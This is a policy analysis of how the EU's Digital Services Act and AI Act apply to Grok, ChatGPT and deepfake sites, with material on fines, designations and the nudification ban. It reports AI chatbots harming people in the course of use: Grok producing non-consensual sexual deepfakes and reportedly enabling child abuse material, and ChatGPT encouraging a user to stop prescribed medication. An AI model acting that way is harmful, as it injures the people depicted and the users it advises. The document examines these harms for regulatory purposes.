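In June 2026 the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an elected US politician, on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises the investigation and adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions circulated openly. SpaceX, the Musk company whose stock market filing covers Grok, estimated the legal risks linked to the chatbot at more than €460 million. These findings show that xAI had not solved the problem, but they are weaker evidence against X. The images were on Grok.com, so the Commission would first have to show that the website is a related system.

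Tests published in September give more direct evidence about the platform. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*. A separate New York Times experiment found that people were still sharing such material on X, including items that authorities had already flagged. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian account of the same tests, describes X as having restrained Grok but failed to deal with its users. The evidence about what users upload is therefore stronger than the evidence about what Grok was still producing by the autumn.

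Musk has denied being aware of "any naked underage images" from Grok (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). This denial is compatible with the centre's entire estimate for January, since a picture of a child in a bikini is not a naked image.

### The €120 million fine and the American objection

In December 2025, the Commission fined X for breaching transparency duties, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The fine did not concern Grok. X sold blue checkmarks that misled people about which accounts were verified, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and did not give researchers proper access to public data.

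The action plan that followed does not mention Grok either. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a better advertising archive and free, faster access to public data for eligible researchers. X will also stop forbidding those researchers to collect the data automatically. The European Board for Digital Services considered the audit measures insufficient, and therefore the plan as a whole. The Commission accepted the plan anyway on 15 July (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026) and told X to take account of several points that the Board had raised. X has six months to carry out the plan.

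The plan could still matter for Grok indirectly. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, complains that X blocked the organisation's research into AI-made sexual images on the platform, a problem that Marsh says goes well beyond Grok. If X keeps its promises, outsiders should be able to measure the next surge in such images without relying on a handful of groups and a commercial data supplier.

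X and the US government object that the DSA is a tool of censorship and that the Commission uses it against American companies. The censorship objection is serious because a company that risks a heavy fine for failing to reduce loosely defined risks, some of which arise from lawful content, has a reason to remove more than the law forbids. American firms also run many of the largest services, so they bear much of the burden whatever the Commission intends. In court, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission's reading of the rule against deceptive design conflicts with the DSA's own aim of promoting free speech.

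On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support the challenge at the EU's General Court. Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws to protect its citizens, and that the Commission enforces them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). He also stressed that the judges are fully independent (AFP, *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine*, 2026).

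The record of fines does not support the claim of anti-American bias. Of the three companies that the Commission had fined under the DSA by November 2026, X paid the least, and the other two, Temu and AliExpress, are Chinese-owned shopping platforms. The censorship argument is very weak for sexualised images of children. It is stronger for images of adults, where the estimates mix abusive images with some that may be lawful, such as satire or images made with consent. The Commission's findings would probably be easiest to defend if they relied on illegal images and the missing report rather than on the broad category of "sexualised" content.

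### Temu and the pace of the case

Campaigners complain of the opposite, that the Commission does too little and takes too long. Marsh wants it to do more against AI-made sexual images. Vergnolle asks what it can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if it cannot enforce the law against child sexual abuse material, which is the most clearly illegal. Vergnolle also doubts that new rules, such as the ban on "nudification" tools that took effect in December 2026, are better than enforcing the existing ones.

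The Temu decision is the best evidence that breaking the existing rules can bring serious penalties, because the company was fined €200 million for a bad risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine how its recommender system and influencer programmes could spread those products further. To show the real level of risk, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on the site, and a very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests.

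The Commission therefore treats a poor assessment as a serious breach in its own right, and will test a company's account of its risks against outside evidence. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) draws the same lesson from Temu and from the Commission's preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, in which it called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". X is vulnerable by this standard, because it seems to have left Grok out of its assessment altogether, whereas Temu did assess the risk of illegal products, though badly. But nobody doubted that Temu's recommender system was part of Temu, so the decision does not clarify what counts as a related system.

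The campaigners are partly right about the Commission's speed. By early December 2026, the Grok proceedings had been open for a little over ten months, and the Commission had published no preliminary findings on Grok. Reaching that stage took about seven months in its first case against X, nine in the Temu case, fifteen in the AliExpress case and far longer in the case over Meta's scam advertisements. Ten months is ordinary for the DSA, but the Commission had promised to investigate Grok "as a matter of priority".

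Ordinary DSA proceedings are still very slow compared with an image generator that produced some three million sexualised pictures in eleven days. The Commission had said it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments, but X had already restricted the feature by then, which probably made an urgent order harder to justify. It is unclear how much the DSA contributed to those restrictions, because authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia, France and elsewhere were also investigating. X's obligation to keep its Grok records expires at the end of December 2026, so the Commission will have to extend it again if it wants the records preserved for the rest of the case.

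## Which services and which law: ChatGPT and the overlap with the AI Act

In the Grok case the Commission could start from X, a platform it had designated in 2023. ChatGPT was not part of a designated platform, so the Commission first had to decide whether the DSA's definitions covered a chatbot. Legal scholars had disagreed about this since 2023.

### Content from users and content from a model

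The legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023 that the definition of hosting did not fit generative models, because someone who types a prompt asks for information instead of supplying it. They also cited a Court of Justice ruling that a company can lose its status as a host if it gives up its neutrality, for instance by promoting its users' material. A company whose model writes the text is even less neutral. They wanted lawmakers to extend the DSA's main moderation rules, such as the procedure for reporting illegal content, to generative models rather than leave chatbots to AI law alone.

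Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that users do provide some of the material. ChatGPT stores prompts so that users can return to their conversations. Paying users can also build and publish "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files. The argument works well for public custom GPTs, which resemble posts on a platform, although the number of people who use them is unknown. It is weaker for prompts, which stay private by default. It also does not refute the main point of Hacker and colleagues, because the harm usually comes from the chatbot's answer, which no user supplied.

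The definition of a search engine avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require users to supply the content. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall that they proposed this classification for ChatGPT in 2023, when it was about to gain access to the web. Recital 119 of the AI Act, which became law a year later, supports this classification. It calls for a "technology-neutral" reading of the DSA and gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer.

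*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) predicted that most generative AI products would escape the strictest duties because they do not disseminate information to the public. This may still be true of most products, but a service can qualify as a search engine without disseminating information to the public.

One technical weakness remains, because a search engine must also be an "intermediary service" and the DSA lists only three kinds: transmission, temporary storage (caching) and hosting. Lorente and Gardhouse solve this by treating search engines as hosts, because these engines store queries. A court could disagree, but its reasoning would also threaten the designations of Google Search and Bing. Only a legal challenge would settle the point, and OpenAI seems unlikely to bring one. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general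 search engine duties in its transparency reports since 2024. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reported no public challenge when the Commission announced its decision.

### The designation and the chats it may not cover

In October 2025 the Commission was still saying only that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into another service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. It designated ChatGPT itself on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the designation threshold and up from 120.4 million the previous autumn.

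The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The Next Web reported that the deadline was the end of November, but also that the company had four months, which would run to the end of December.

Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT for Europe. It will have to assess the risks of this advertising and publish an archive of the advertisements. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover media pluralism, because ChatGPT's choice of sources affects which publishers people see.

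It is unsettled whether any of this applies to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of queries. The Commission's public notice does not address conversations without a search. In an earlier statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, the Commission described ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". That wording describes the whole chatbot, but ChatGPT fits the definition because it searches the web.

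Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it is offline, because training stores knowledge in the model in a way that works like an index. This stretches the definition too far because, unlike the chatbot in recital 119, a model that answers from its training does not search any websites.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argue more convincingly that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Search and chat share an interface, and ChatGPT can start a search automatically, so users cannot easily tell which one they are using. But they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, a precedent that could help OpenAI keep plain chat out of scope.

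Whether the DSA covers conversations in which ChatGPT looks nothing up matters most for mental health. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation into a user whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop taking prescribed medication. A chatbot can do this without looking anything up. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show whether the company accepts that such conversations are covered. If the assessment leaves them out, the Commission will have to object, and a court may have to define "related system".

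### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider", who develops an AI system or model and offers it on the market, and on the "deployer", who uses a system under its own authority. Its recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, explain how it fits with the DSA. Under recital 118, AI built into a designated service falls under the DSA's rules on risk. The provider is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Recitals 120 and 136 link the labelling of AI content to the DSA, because marks in AI output help large services find deceptive material, especially about elections. The law firm Goodwin's *Three Laws, One Challenge* treats recitals 118 and 136 as explicitly acknowledging that the two laws intersect.

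Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the labelling duties. Providers must mark generated images, audio, video and text as artificial. This goes further than the DSA's example on marking AI content, which omits text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) quotes a separate rule for text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Deployers must disclose that AI wrote such text, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

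The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then test the model against attack, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 Key Definitions* summarises the threshold and most of these duties.

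### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Systemic risk under the DSA comes from a service's very large audience, while under the AI Act it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread to every product built on them. A mediocre image generator on a huge social network can pose a systemic risk under the DSA but not under the AI Act. The reverse is true of a powerful model that few people in the EU use.

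Sexual deepfakes show the practical difference between the two laws. The DSA's list of risks includes gender-based violence. Under the AI Act, a code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. According to the European Policy Centre's *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy*, the code does not classify gender-based violence as a systemic risk. Model providers decide case by case whether it is one.

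The difference also makes the presumption in recital 118 awkward. A good DSA assessment of ChatGPT's election answers would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a computer network. The exception for risks outside the DSA may therefore have to cover many of the model's risks. The Commission could help by publishing a decision on which model risks a DSA assessment can cover.

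### Who supervises AI inside very large services

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act for AI systems that are designated services or are built into one. The same applies, with some exceptions, when one company or group develops both the model and the system based on it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

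ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. Grok's separate website probably qualifies on the second, because xAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The AI Office could therefore act on the website under the AI Act even if a court decided that the website was neither part of X nor a related system under the DSA.

Recital 32 of the amendments makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI in these services. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The officials enforcing the two laws all work for the Commission, but they need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. Without that consent, they could have to request the same documents twice.

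### What the ban on nudification tools forbids

The amendments also ban AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. This ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for this purpose. A provider of a general image tool can also break it if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work against foreseeable misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

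The ban is narrower than its name suggests, because it does not cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or explicit activity. Many of the bikini images that Grok made in January 2026 would probably have been lawful under it. The AI Office's first decision on a general-purpose tool should show how many failures a provider can have before its safeguards count as inadequate.

### One picture under both laws

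Suppose a very large platform has its own chatbot. A user uploads a photograph of a colleague, asks the chatbot to remove her clothes and posts the result, and other people copy it to a small website.

| Step | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The platform launches the chatbot | The platform's provider must assess the risk first if a critical impact is likely, and reduce it | The chatbot's provider must have adequate safeguards against making such images |
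| The user asks for the image | The platform's measures should deal with foreseeable misuse | The ban applies to the user only if the user is a deployer |
| The chatbot makes it | No duty for the single image, but it may be evidence of poor mitigation | The provider must mark the image as artificial, and may have broken the ban |
| The user posts it | The platform must handle reports of illegal content and reduce the risk of its spread | The user must disclose that it is a deepfake, if the user is a deployer |
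| Others copy it to a small website | The website must handle reports, but has no duty to assess systemic risk | No duty for merely storing the image |

The user may not be liable under either law. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A court might decide that publishing a sexual image of a colleague is not a personal activity, but until one does, the user's liability under the AI Act is doubtful. Criminal law can cover some of these cases. *Non-consensual intimate image abuse is booming in Europe*, an interview published by the European Economic and Social Committee, notes that EU law already defines sharing such images as violence.

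Labels also do little for the victim, since a picture marked as artificial is just as humiliating. Neither law sets a fixed deadline for removing it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

### Do the laws complement or duplicate each other?

The example is good evidence that the laws complement each other, because the AI Act covers the tool, the DSA covers the service where the picture spreads, and neither would be enough alone. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues found that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted individually.

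Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA* reported in October 2025 that the same study found the laws together create significant complexity, including redundant impact assessments. *AI Act and DSA* is more critical, arguing that legal uncertainty pushes providers into costly evaluations that demonstrate compliance instead of preventing harm. It calls for a more precise classification of systemic risks.

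The 2026 amendments address part of this criticism by putting both laws under the Commission for the largest services. But the assessments remain separate, and the limits on sharing information could make duplication worse. Comparing what OpenAI has to file for ChatGPT under each law in 2027 would be the best evidence. If most of the analysis is the same, the critics are right about duplication, but there is much less to simplify if the DSA documents deal with users and the AI Act documents with the model's capabilities.

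### Should the AI Act lead?

The case for putting the AI Act first is that it reaches the company that makes the model. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) argued that platform duties cannot reach the developers of the models that platforms use. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) describes the same gap in the Grok case, where the Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok itself. Fixing the model itself should also protect people who use it through services too small for the DSA's strictest duties.

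The argument is strongest when a platform licenses its model from another company, as Microsoft did for Bing's chatbot. It is much weaker for ChatGPT because OpenAI both makes the model and runs the service, so it can change the model to comply with the DSA.

The AI Act is also less useful on speech. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) finds that it does not address content moderation or freedom of expression, but relies for this on a 2023 work that predates the final text. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that the DSA suits generative AI better because it requires audits, disclosures on moderation and yearly assessments of harm to society. That seems right for false answers about elections, where the harm depends on who is asking and how many people see the reply, but the AI Act is better suited to dangerous capabilities.

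Much of this depends on whether Article 35 of the DSA can oblige a provider to retrain its model or to demand changes from a supplier, which a ruling would settle. If Article 35 can do so, the AI Act has less of an advantage over the DSA.

### Deepfakes of members of the European Parliament

Both laws are hardest to enforce on small websites. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic images. The headline figure in their audit, published by Agora Digital, is 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women.

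Only eight of the 50 MEPs, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves live on the sites. For 22 MEPs, the researchers found "gateway" pages that put a biography or portrait beside a link to an AI undressing tool. For 37, search results led to content that could no longer be found, some of which may never have existed. These groups overlap. The figure of 50 therefore measures exposure to this trade, not the number of MEPs who appear in deepfakes. The eight may be an undercount, because the method could find only pages that Google had indexed.

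The 200 sites are small, and many operate from outside the EU. The DSA only requires them to respond to reports, so a victim must first find the image. Shultz and colleagues conclude that the DSA's strongest duties do not cover the places where most of the harm occurs.

This is a serious limit, but people often reach small sites through large services. Google Search, a designated search engine, still returned results for ten MEPs from a deepfake site almost four months after authorities had seized it. The Commission could treat this as a failure to reduce a systemic risk. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a seized domain automatically, an improvement that seems to take little effort.

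The nudification ban applies to tools of any size, so it should cover the apps behind the gateway pages. But national authorities will supervise many of these apps, because the AI Office is responsible only for systems in designated services or from companies that also make the model. The operators are often anonymous or offshore. Shultz and colleagues say that EU data protection law already prohibits these images and that the main problem is weak enforcement.

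That supports the view that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding more. Marsh of AlgorithmWatch told the EESC that implementation of the AI Act and other rules was stalling in a deregulatory mood. The 2026 amendments partly support this complaint, since they postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by a year or more, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. But the new ban on undressing tools seems justified, because existing law did not clearly forbid companies from offering them.

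Repeating the audit in late 2027 would be a fair test of the ban and the DSA. Fewer working links to undressing tools would suggest that the ban is having an effect, and fewer search results from seized sites would suggest that the DSA is. If neither number falls, the EU will have little reason to expect another prohibition to achieve more.
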